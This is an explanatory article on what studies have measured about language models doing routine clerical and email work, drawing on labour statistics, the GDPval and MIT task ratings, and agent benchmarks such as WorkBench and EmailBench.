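# Language models in routine email and clerical work: what has been measured about productivity

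## What routine office work is and how its productivity is measured

Routine office work follows known procedures. It includes email, scheduling, record keeping, form filling, document preparation and answering standard enquiries. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work, and since 2023 large employers have been giving them to staff, hoping to increase output per paid hour. Economists and government researchers have tried to measure whether the models do this. Their results differ, partly because they count different things.

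A supplier writes to a company asking why it hasn't paid an invoice that was due two weeks ago. The message goes to an accounts payable clerk, who handles the bills the company owes. Suppose the clerk needs ten minutes to deal with it, split as follows (the minutes are invented for illustration).

| Step | What the clerk does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens the message and finds the invoice number and amount | 1 |
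| Classify | Recognises a payment query, not a new bill or a complaint | 0.5 |
| Look up | Finds the invoice in the accounting software and compares it with the order | 3 |
| Decide | Sees that the invoice lists 12 boxes and the order 10, and chooses what to do | 1 |
| Draft | Writes a reply that explains the delay | 2.5 |
| Send | Checks the address and attachments, and sends | 0.5 |
| Record | Notes the query and the reply on the supplier's account | 1.5 |

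Most of this appears in the official description of the job. O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, built from surveys of workers and, in some cases, with help from occupation experts. O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview* reports over 900 occupation profiles and more than 19,000 task statements. Researchers like it because it gives them a ready list of tasks to test. The entry for this clerk, O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, has 28 tasks, and the invoice email draws on at least four of them: matching order forms with invoices, looking up accounts to answer questions, reporting discrepancies and handling routine correspondence. A test of how well a model handles "routine correspondence" would therefore cover little beyond the two and a half minutes of drafting.

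The work is routine because a procedure settles most of it, but the procedure doesn't cover everything. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, auditing clerks may correct small errors, such as transcription slips, and typically notify senior staff of major discrepancies. A clerk can probably correct an invoice that lists two extra boxes. An email in which a supplier disputes the contract, or asks in passing for payment to a new bank account, should go to senior staff, though it may look much like a routine one. An expensive mistake is most likely in the step that takes one minute in the table.

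One way to use a model in this sequence is assistance, in which a person does the task with the model's help and remains responsible for the result. If the model writes the reply instantly and the clerk spends one minute checking it, drafting falls from 2.5 minutes to one and the whole job from 10 minutes to 8.5, a saving of 15 percent. Even a draft that needed no checking would save only a quarter of the time, because the other steps still take 7.5 minutes. Larger savings require giving the model access to the mailbox and the accounts.

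In unattended automation, the model does the task from start to finish and a person at most checks the result. This usually takes an agent, which is a language model that performs a series of actions in software, such as reading a mailbox and updating a record. The clerk's ten minutes could then shrink to almost nothing, apart from review time, the time a person spends checking a model's output. A clerk can judge a reply's politeness at a glance, but checking its accuracy means opening the invoice and the order again, which was the longest step to begin with. Checking every reply properly therefore brings back much of the original work, while an employer who skips the check accepts that some wrong answers will go out to suppliers.

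### Who does the work

Office and administrative support is the largest major occupational group in the United States, with 11.4 percent of employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 17.75 million jobs in the group, at a median wage of $22.81 an hour, compared with $24.51 for all occupations. The annual medians are $47,450 and $50,980, according to the bureau's overview of the group. The bureau's household survey, which counts people rather than jobs, found about 15.8 million people in these occupations, about 11.3 million of them women.

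The group is broader than routine office work because it includes mail carriers and emergency dispatchers. The table lists the occupations closest to the subject, with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

| Occupation | US jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, 2025 | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | $44,770 | −5.3% |
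| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | $45,010 | −6.0% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,889,800 | $47,540 | −6.0% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | $50,670 | −5.6% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | $38,010 | −1.7% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | $58,260 | −15.9% |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | $41,340 | −25.5% |

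The first five rows add up to about 9.6 million jobs. Data entry, perhaps the first job people think of when they talk about automating clerical work, is much smaller, with about one keyer for every twenty general office clerks. The general clerks' work is also much more varied. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *General Office Clerks* lists answering telephones and emails, sorting mail, scheduling appointments, receiving visitors, editing memos, filing and data entry, and adds that the duties often change daily with the employer's needs. A language model can do some of these tasks from a mailbox, but it cannot receive visitors. The occupational labels also don't divide the work neatly. The Bureau's *Financial Clerks* says that procurement clerks answer suppliers' questions about the status of orders, so in some companies a query like the one about the unpaid invoice may go to a different clerk.

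The projections in the last column are not evidence about what language models have done so far. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the whole group will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other group, and names automation tools, including those that use AI, as a likely cause. But the Bureau assumes that labour productivity will grow in line with past experience, says it has no data on how AI might raise productivity faster in some industries than in others, and adjusts for new technology only where the evidence is convincing. The wage survey is also slow to reflect change, because its May 2025 edition pools answers that employers gave from November 2022 onwards.

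Nearly everyone who works at a desk does some clerical work, not only clerks. The best measurement of how much comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Before any of them received Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, they spent an average of 11.7 hours a week reading and answering email, more than a quarter of a typical working week. They replied to only about 14 separate threads a week.

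The figure comes from software logs, which are better than a guess but still crude. They start counting when a worker opens an email and can continue until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening another, so they probably include some time spent on other things. The firms were also early adopters that had volunteered for a trial, and the workers were heavy users of Microsoft's office software. Even allowing generously for these limits, email takes up several hours of an ordinary professional's week. A manager who earns three times as much as a clerk may spend a day each week on work much like the clerk's.

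### What "low-skilled" means

People who write about AI at work often ask whether it helps "low-skilled" workers most. Studies use the term for workers with low pay, little experience, or poor performance on some measure, and these groups overlap less than one might expect.

By pay, clerical workers sit a little below the middle of the American labour market, well above its bottom. The median bookkeeping clerk earns $24.36 an hour, fifteen cents less than the median for all jobs, while the median cashier earns $32,880 a year. (Whether such pay also shows what the work is worth is a separate and harder question.)

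The occupations rank differently by training. General office clerks typically need a high school diploma and up to a month of instruction on the job. Bookkeeping clerks typically need some college and a moderate period of training afterward, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. O*NET OnLine puts them in its "medium preparation" band, alongside electricians, where one or two years of training are usual. A new bookkeeping clerk and one with twenty years of experience share an occupation and a line in the wage tables, so these categories don't show how experienced a worker is.

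Performance differs from pay and experience because researchers measure it against other people in the same study. In a customer support team where most people earn close to the occupation's median of about $21.50 an hour, researchers can still rank agents by how many problems they solve. If the bottom fifth gain the most from a model, that finding applies within one occupation and doesn't show that receptionists gain more than lawyers. Some people also score badly on a first test through bad luck and tend to do better on the second with or without a model, so the fair comparison is with equally low scorers who had no model. "Low-paid", "inexperienced" and "low-performing" are safer terms than "low-skilled", which could mean any of the three.

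### Time, quality and output

Time per task is the simplest measure, and the one most easily mistaken for productivity. A clerk who handles only supplier queries, at ten minutes each, answers six an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour day. If an assistant saves the clerk 30 minutes over those 48 queries, time per query falls by about 6 percent.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a clerk who answers 48 emails in an eight-hour day starts finishing them half an hour sooner, whether productivity rises depends on how that half-hour is used. If the clerk waits for more emails, the employer still pays for eight hours and output stays at six emails an hour. If the clerk uses the time to answer more emails, an average of 3.2 a day at the new pace, output rises to 6.4 an hour, a gain of 6.7 percent. The gain is the same if the clerk still answers 48 emails but works, and is paid for, only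 seven and a half hours.

Saving time does not automatically increase output or reduce payroll costs. Suppliers do not send more emails because a clerk has become faster, so output rises only if there is a backlog or other useful work to do. It is also hard to cut half an hour from one person's paid day. Sixteen clerks who each save 30 minutes a day free eight hours, the equivalent of a full-time post, but payroll costs fall only after someone redistributes the work. A clerk may also use the time to work more calmly or check more carefully, a benefit that a count of emails per hour does not measure.

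Total factor productivity compares output with all inputs combined, including labour, equipment and computing. At the median wage, eight hours of the clerk's time cost $194.88, and seven and a half cost $182.70. If the shorter day requires $5 of software, and other inputs such as the desk are ignored, the same 48 replies take $187.70 of inputs. Output per dollar of input then rises by 3.8 percent, while labour productivity rises by 6.7 percent. If the software cost $12.18 a day, the same as the half-hour of labour saved, labour productivity would still rise by 6.7 percent but total factor productivity would not change. The actual break-even price is somewhat higher because the official wage leaves out benefits and overtime, and it would be much lower in a country where clerks earn less.

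All of this assumes that the replies are as good as before, and quality is the hardest of these things to measure. If three of the 48 replies give the wrong reason for the delay and each takes ten minutes to correct, the whole saving is lost. A study that timed only the first reply would leave out that extra work. Researchers usually have graders score the work against a list of requirements, and some then combine the score with the time taken.

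*AI and the future of work*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a pilot trial that measured both quality and speed. The institute gave four general work tasks to 500 people recruited online, some of whom could use a language model released in early 2025, and recorded their scores, time taken and points per minute. On average, people with the model scored 25 percent more points and 61 percent more points per minute, with no statistically significant difference in time. The gains varied by task. On one that involved interpreting information for others, the model cut the time by 42 percent and left quality unchanged. On two others, quality rose by 22 and 23 percent and speed did not change. A trial that measured only time or only quality would have missed the model's benefit on some of these tasks.

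Using points per minute avoids that problem by treating every extra minute as adding the same amount of quality. As the AI Security Institute points out, a score of 10 in five minutes then counts as much as a score of 20 in ten. That is reasonable for some work, but not for the unpaid invoice, because half of a correct answer in half the time means the supplier has to write in again.

Many people in company studies never use the tools they are given, which also complicates measurement. An intent-to-treat estimate is the average effect on everyone offered a tool, whether or not they used it. By this measure, workers randomly chosen to receive the assistant in the Copilot trial spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Dillon and colleagues estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours a week for workers who became regular users because of the offer, meaning they used the assistant in at least half of the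 weeks.

The second number is in effect the first divided by the share of workers who became regular users because of the offer, a little over a third. This assumes that only those workers saved time, so if lighter users also saved some, 3.6 hours is too high. A company that buys licences for a whole department should expect a saving closer to the smaller figure, at least until habits change. Both figures measure only time. The workers replied to about as many threads as before, and the researchers could not see the content of anything they wrote.

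## Blind comparisons of model output with workers' output

The Copilot trial does not show whether a model's reply to a supplier is as good as a clerk's. Someone who knows the job has to read the reply and judge it, preferably without knowing who or what wrote it. Two large studies do this in different ways. Researchers at MIT's FutureTech group showed workers a model's output and asked whether a manager would accept it. OpenAI showed professionals two pieces of work, one by a model and one by a person, and asked which was better. A model's work can easily be good enough for a manager to accept and still be worse than a person's.

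### Output that a manager would accept

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the MIT results. The July 2026 version uses 60,845 ratings of model output for 6,648 O\*NET tasks. It covers more tasks than the first version, and its numbers are different.

The team used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 of 18,786 task statements (63 percent) on which a language model might save a worker at least 10 percent of the time. GPT-5 turned these into assignments of about 150 words that contained all the information needed for an answer. Each assignment went to five of the 41 models tested, which were released between June 2023 and August 2025, and answers were limited to 700 words. The judges lived in the United States, had at least six months' experience in the occupation and were not told that the answers came from AI. They confirmed that the assignment was realistic,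 rated the five answers and estimated how long the job would take a person.

Ratings ran from 1 to 9 and reflected how a manager would see the answer. A 1 meant starting again from scratch, a 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing, and a 7 or higher meant it could be used without editing. A 7 was "minimally sufficient", meeting the requirements of the task but possibly falling below the average worker's standard. An 8 matched that standard and a 9 exceeded it.

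| Quality of the answer | All tasks | 10-minute task | 100-minute task | 1,000-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better | 60.0% | 68% | 62% | 55% |
| Average worker's standard or better | 49.7% | 58% | 51% | 45% |
| Better than the average worker | 27.0% | 33% | 28% | 24% |

The "all tasks" column gives the share of answers that reached each threshold. The columns to its right follow from curves that the team fitted to the ratings. At the lowest threshold, the curve is

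log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person),

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. A ten-minute task has a base-10 logarithm of 1, which gives log-odds of 0.75 and a success rate of 68 percent. Making the task ten times longer subtracts another 0.27, or six to seven percentage points.

Success rates fell only gradually as tasks got longer. Models still produced something usable more than half the time on reports that take two working days, but they failed on about a third of ten-minute jobs, and clerical work consists largely of short jobs. These results give little support to employers' hopes that models would handle small tasks almost perfectly and struggle only with big ones.

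For office and administrative support, the success rate at the lowest threshold was 63.9 percent, from 5,680 ratings. That was in the middle of the 22 job families in the survey, but higher than for the other desk jobs, including management (56.0 percent), business and financial operations (55.6 percent) and law (49.8 percent, the lowest). Rates were higher still for the written parts of manual jobs, with 69.0 percent for installation, maintenance and repair. Task length mattered even less for office tasks than for others, with a tenfold increase lowering the success rate by about three percentage points. The office tasks took people 3.2 hours on average, so the typical task was much larger than a reply to a supplier.

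The 63.9 percent is also an average over all 41 models, some of them from 2023, and newer models did better. Among the leading models of each period, success on tasks of about 90 minutes rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The gain was 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 at the lowest threshold, and 78 to 91 percent for work better than the average worker's, but they regard these as upper bounds because progress may slow. Their fitted trend implies about 81 percent on a 90-minute task for a leading model released in December 2026, more than a year after the last model that was rated.

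The survey leaves out most of the work that makes the unpaid-invoice query slow. Because each assignment had to contain every relevant fact, a model never had to find the invoice, open the accounts or ask a colleague. The researchers acknowledge that their assignments cannot represent work that depends on software or repeated exchanges with other people. They also removed tasks that a text answer couldn't complete, so the 63.9 percent figure applies to a selected part of office work, probably one that favours the models.

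The judges are another source of doubt. The team threw out and replaced about 43 percent of the data it first collected, because participants failed attention checks, gave repetitive ratings or spent almost no time on the pages. It could directly confirm the work histories of only some of the remaining participants, though the ratings from those it confirmed did not differ meaningfully from the others'. The filtering makes the remaining ratings more credible, but a judge who spends a few minutes on an answer is more likely to notice a rude tone than a wrong figure.

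### Model against professional

For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, to turn real work into test tasks. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the finished work the professional produced. The full set has 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI ran its human comparisons on 220 of them, five for each occupation.

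Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's work with the human work, without labels, and judged the model's better, as good or worse. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI had each model attempt each task three times and had three people grade each attempt. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and output from xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name.

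Some of the tasks are clerical. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* mentions one that involves emailing a reply to a dissatisfied customer. Another, for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, is to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF that explains how to manage reservations.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) covers the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of nine sectors. These include customer service representatives, medical secretaries and administrative assistants, order clerks, and shipping, receiving and inventory clerks. The paper leaves out general office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, who together hold about five million American jobs.

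The tasks in the 220-task set are also long. Half take a professional five hours or more, and the shortest takes 30 minutes. OpenAI used a model to flag proposed tasks as too simple if they looked like five minutes' work, although a clerk's day is full of such tasks.

In the first round, in 2025, graders judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, at least as good as the professional's 47.6 percent of the time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reported a figure of 38.8 percent for GPT-5. Clerks' tasks were among those the models did best. Claude won or tied 81 percent of the time against counter and rental clerks and 76 percent against shipping, receiving and inventory clerks, compared with 17 percent against industrial engineers and 2 percent against audio and video technicians.

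Patwardhan and colleagues report the results for medical secretaries and customer service representatives only as bars on a chart. Exact figures would add little, because each occupation's score rests on five tasks, and replacing one task could move the score by as much as 20 percentage points. The clerks' high scores are more convincing as a group, since they fit the broader finding that models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as tasks grew longer.

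The results by file type are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 46 percent on PDFs, 45 percent on Excel files and 48 percent on PowerPoint presentations, but only 14 percent on plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22 percent. The low plain-text rates are surprising, because language models produce text more easily than other formats. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work, so the format may not be the cause. In the MIT survey, all the answers were plain text and most office answers passed, though against a lower standard. The file-type figures alone are therefore weak evidence that models write bad emails.

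### How bad the failures were

OpenAI asked other experts in the occupation to rate how serious the failures were in a sample of GPT-5 outputs that had lost to human work. The experts rated nearly half acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 26 percent bad and unfit for use, and about 3 percent catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. In the other 23 percent, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work.

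GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons. If 29 percent of those losses were bad or catastrophic, then about 18 percent of all its work was unfit for use and the other 82 percent was at least acceptable. This rough estimate assumes that the sample was typical and that none of the winning or tying work was unusable. "Acceptable" is also a looser standard than the MIT survey's lowest threshold, because the experts did not have to confirm that the work needed no edits. Even so, GPT-5 matched or beat an experienced professional in about 39 percent of comparisons, while by this estimate around 80 percent of its work was usable.

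The catastrophic failures amount to a little under 2 percent of all GPT-5's work. At that rate, a clerk's 48 email replies a day would include nearly one such failure. The rate for short emails is probably lower, since models do better on short tasks and newer models do better generally. But a failure rate that sounds small for seven-hour reports would be alarming for a mailbox, and GDPval doesn't directly measure the rate for email.

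When graders preferred the human work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often omitted promised files or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions better, but its formatting was poor. Its win rate rose by about five percentage points when OpenAI told it to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, and gave it other advice on presentation. GDPval results therefore depend partly on how carefully someone has set the model up. An office that pastes a request into a chat window may get worse results than the benchmark suggests.

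The quality of the instructions also affects model output. Graders considered 89 percent of GDPval's tasks well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length on average, omitting details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. OpenAI ran this experiment on an earlier version of the task set, so the scores are not comparable with the main results, and the finding that GPT-5 did worse is more informative than how much worse it did.

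Clerks often get vague requests. For example, a supplier asking about an unpaid invoice may not mention the two extra boxes, so the clerk has to find out about them before explaining the delay. GDPval and the MIT survey mostly give the model this kind of information at the start.

### Newer scores, and rankings without people

Models have improved a great deal since the first GDPval results. In a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best model won or tied in roughly 74 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives higher figures for several later models, which are shown here with the original results.

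| Model | Maker | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 84.9% |

OpenAI sets parity at 50 percent, which is slightly too low for a measure that counts ties in the model's favour. If a model and a professional are equally good and graders call a tie in 20 percent of comparisons, each wins 40 percent, and the model's "wins or ties" come to 60 percent. In general, parity is 50 percent plus half the tie rate. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6 percent was therefore below parity, though perhaps not by much. GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent would be parity only if graders had called a tie in about 70 percent of comparisons, so it is much more likely that GPT-5.5 beat the professionals more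 often than it lost to them.

This result makes the 2025 scores out of date as a guide to what models can do. But it applies only to well-specified, self-contained tasks, and graders' verdicts depend partly on taste. OpenAI found that two experts judging the same piece of work agreed only 71 percent of the time.

For models released after GPT-5.5, the most convenient comparison is the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models with one another and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points, so the order of the top three could easily be different.

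An Elo rating has meaning only relative to other ratings. On the usual scale, a player *d* points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Artificial Analysis fixed a DeepSeek model at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 is 266 points ahead of that model and should win about 82 percent of their comparisons. If the company had fixed the DeepSeek model at 600 instead, every rating would be 1,000 points lower and every prediction would be the same.

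The ranking includes no human work, so it cannot show whether any of the models matches a person. Claude Opus 5.5 could be rated 1866 whether all the models were worse than a competent clerk or all were better. The 82 percent is easily confused with the figures in the table above, but it describes wins over another model. Artificial Analysis could add a human comparison by entering the professionals' original work as if it came from another model. The professionals would then have a rating, and readers could see how many models rated higher.

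### The worker on the other side of the comparison

Whether a model is "as good as a worker" depends on the worker, and GDPval used unusually good ones. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted about one applicant in ten, looked for a history of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and paid at least $40 an hour, far above the typical clerk's wage.

An employer considering a model for routine letters needs to know whether its letters are good enough. A loss to someone with 14 years' experience doesn't show that they aren't, because many of the people now paid to write routine letters would lose too. For low-paid work, a GDPval win rate therefore probably understates how often a model's output is good enough. The calculation for GPT-5 above suggests that the difference can be very large.

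Much of an experienced clerk's value comes from knowing a particular workplace, such as which suppliers always round up their invoices and which manager has to approve an exception. GDPval leaves out work that relies heavily on such tacit knowledge, as well as work that needs proprietary software or conversations with other people, so the professionals competed without some of their main advantages. Parity in GDPval is good evidence about writing and preparing documents, but it does not show parity in the job as a whole.

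The MIT survey addresses the employer's question more directly, but it includes no output from real workers. Its judges compared each answer with their own idea of an average worker's. The same answers succeeded 60 percent of the time when they only had to be "minimally sufficient" and 27 percent of the time when they had to be better than average. The right threshold depends on the document. A note confirming a meeting room need only be correct and clear, while a letter about a disputed hospital bill probably needs more.

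Mertens and colleagues did not collect human answers, which also makes the models' 64 percent pass rate hard to interpret, because clerks too send replies that a manager would want to change. The models' rate would be poor if the judges had passed 95 percent of clerks' answers under the same conditions, but nearly level if they had passed 70 percent. Mixing a few human answers into each batch of five would have provided the comparison with little extra work.

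### Sorting messages and extracting data

Graders' preferences are a reasonable way to judge a letter, which has no single right version, but a bad way to judge tasks such as sorting incoming messages or copying figures from invoices into a spreadsheet. Those tasks usually have a right answer, so they should be judged by error rate. The best test would give the same messages or documents to a model and to the people who normally handle them, and count the errors of both against an agreed answer key.

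Neither GDPval nor the MIT survey measures error rates. The nearest figures come from Patwardhan and colleagues, who sorted the graders' written explanations by type of failure. Graders gave factual errors as a reason in 2.2 percent of GPT-5's samples, 2.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's, 3.2 percent of Grok 4's and 3.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures may understate how often the models made errors, because a grader comparing two long documents may miss a wrong figure or not mention one that didn't affect the verdict. The researchers also observed that all of the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. They did not count the professionals' own mistakes, so even a complete count for the models could not be compared with a count for the workers.

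A comparison also has to specify whether it measures accuracy per field or per document. Suppose a model reads invoices with ten fields each, such as the date, supplier and amount, and gets 99 percent of fields right. If the errors are independent, only about 90 percent of invoices (0.99¹⁰) are entirely correct, and the clerk doesn't know which ones need correction. If the errors cluster in a few badly scanned documents, more invoices are entirely correct and the faulty ones are easier to find, so the same field accuracy can require much less checking.

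In email sorting, overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 supplier emails contain a request to change bank details and should go to a senior colleague. A model that files every message as routine is 98 percent accurate but misses all 20. A model that catches 19 of them but also sends the senior colleague 60 harmless messages is only 93.9 percent accurate, yet almost any company would prefer it. A study comparing a model with a clerk therefore has to report how often each misses important messages and how often each escalates harmless ones, and preferably the consequences of both kinds of mistake.

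The GDPval tasks probably include some classification and extraction, since a professional who builds a spreadsheet from reference files first has to find the right numbers. Strong results on the finished spreadsheet are some reason to expect competent extraction. But a grader may prefer a model's spreadsheet for its layout without checking every cell, and routine record keeping depends on accurate entries.

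### Evidence by task

The table shows how well the studies support the claim that a model working alone, with a person at most checking the result, matches the people paid to do each task. The support is much stronger for some office tasks than for others. A weak rating means the evidence is thin, and models may still do the task well.

| Task | Strength of evidence | What the evidence is | What is missing |
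|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and emails from facts supplied | Strong | Mertens and colleagues: 63.9% of office answers usable without edits, across models up to August 2025. OpenAI: GPT-5.5 at 84.9% wins or ties over all GDPval tasks | Ratings of clerks' own drafts; tests on five-minute emails |
| Summarising and reworking documents | Moderate | GDPval tasks that turn reference files into a new document | A separate score for summaries, with a check for omissions |
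| Extracting data | Weak | Patwardhan and colleagues: graders cited factual errors in 2–3% of samples, with older models | Errors per field, for models and clerks on the same documents |
| Classifying messages | Weak | Indirect, through tasks that include some sorting | Missed and false alarms, for models and clerks on the same messages |
| Scheduling | Very weak | Almost none, because both studies leave out extended exchanges between people | Tests with real calendars and several people |
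| Updating records | Very weak | Almost none, because both studies leave out work inside a company's own software | Tests of agents that check the final state of the record |

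## Tests of agents doing multi-step office work

The graders in GDPval and the MIT survey judged finished documents, and the tasks supplied nearly all the facts needed. A clerk has to find the facts first and, after replying, leave the company's records in order. Researchers test whether models can do this by giving an agent a simulated office, with a mailbox, a calendar and a customer database, and checking what it has changed when it stops. In results published in 2026, the best agents scored from under 10 percent to almost 98 percent, depending mostly on the test.

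### One email from start to finish

Suppose a company connects an agent to its accounts payable team's shared mailbox, and a supplier writes in about an unpaid invoice that differs from the order by two boxes. As a clerk would, the agent sorts the message, finds the supplier's account, compares the invoice with the order, and decides whether the team's rules allow it to settle the difference. If they do, it replies to the supplier and adds a note to the account. If they don't, it forwards the case to a manager with enough detail for a decision.

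Each step relies on the earlier ones. If two suppliers have similar names and the agent opens the wrong account, the comparison, the reply and the note will all be wrong, however well written the reply is. Someone who reads only the reply can't detect the mistake.

If a job has *n* steps, each with probability *p* of success, and a single error spoils the job, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98 percent per step, a ten-step job succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰), so the agent would make an error on about nine of the clerk's 48 emails a day. To get 95 percent of ten-step jobs right, it would need 99.5 percent on every step. Like the earlier calculation for invoice fields, this one assumes that errors are independent, and it also assumes that the agent never corrects them. Agents do correct some errors, and errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, so an agent that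 averages 98 percent per step would probably do better than 82 percent.

The usual remedy is a confirmation step, where the agent pauses until a person approves its work. If a check after the fifth step caught every error, only five steps could still cause a failure, and the success rate would rise to about 90 percent (0.98⁵). But if the clerk needs one minute to read each reply and three to reopen the invoice and the order, checking would take 192 minutes a day. Redoing nine failed emails at ten minutes each would bring the total to about 4.7 hours, compared with eight hours without the agent. That saves about 40 percent of the day, a large gain but much less than unattended automation appears to offer.

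The company could check only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and changes of bank details. If eight of the 48 emails lead to such actions, checking those eight in full takes 32 minutes. But errors in the other 40 would go through, and the agent would have to recognise the risky eight every time.

### Two simulated mailboxes

WorkBench, a 2024 test, shows how fast agents have improved at handling simple office requests. Styles and Miller (2026) ran it on 24 models in *WorkBench Revisited*. The simulated office has an inbox of 500 emails, a calendar of 300 events, 200 customer records, a project board and website statistics. The agent receives one of 690 requests and can use any sequence of up to 20 steps to carry it out. A program then compares the contents of the databases with the correct result.

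In March 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43 percent of the tasks. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent. Harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26 percent of tasks to 1.9 percent. Some of the progress came from corrections to the test, which raised GPT-4's score from 49 to 57 percent when Styles and Miller ran it on both versions. After accounting for those corrections, the gain in completed tasks is about 40 points.

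The strongest agents fail much less often than in 2024, but their failures are more likely to cause harm. Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3 percent of tasks and caused harm in 1.9 percent, so about 13 of its 16 failures did damage, compared with less than half of GPT-4's in 2024. These figures suggest the opposite of Styles and Miller's claim that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Cheaper models also do more damage. Kimi K2.6 completed 88.0 percent of tasks at about two cents each, compared with 36 cents for Claude Fable 5, but had harmful side effects in 6.8 percent.

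A newer test from Microsoft, *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), had much less favourable results. It contains 206 requests involving a simulated worker's mailbox, calendar, contacts and to-do list. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 33.5 percent of them, although 99.7 percent of its individual commands ran without an error. It passed eight of nine tasks about folders and 73 percent of those about writing messages, but only two of 12 that changed the calendar and three of 17 that required coordinating several operations.

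Several models took both tests, and the scores are far apart.

| Model | WorkBench tasks completed | EmailBench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 77.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.4% | 22.8% |

WorkBench scores probably overstate how well models would handle real office work. The benchmark's tasks and answers have been online since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and a real inbox is more cluttered, with thousands of old messages and spam. EmailBench has faults that can lower models' scores. Its mailbox does not update properly, so a message that an agent has moved may still appear in its old place. In one failed attempt at sorting an inbox, the agent made 29 calls, created the same three folders twice and ran out of turns, and this fault may have contributed.

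Some EmailBench requests also needed tools that the agents lacked or concerned a different user. But when Singh and colleagues excluded 54 such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell to 28.3 percent, so these problems don't explain the low results. Neither team reports how a human clerk would score. Judging by these two tests, current agents can handle short, clear mailbox requests, but neither percentage measures the share of email work that an agent can do.

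### Records, rules and misleading information

Other tests are closer to the supplier's query because the agent has to consult several records or follow company rules. An early one, *TheAgentCompany* (2024), simulates a software company whose staff, played by language models, can answer the agent's questions. According to *ShellBench* (2026), it has 175 tasks, including 15 administrative, 29 human resources and 12 finance tasks written with two senior professionals from those fields. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) reports that an agent using GPT-4o finished none of the 12 finance tasks and passed eight of their 54 intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4o is now old, but it completed 69 percent of WorkBench's tasks, which suggests that office work becomes much harder when the information is scattered.

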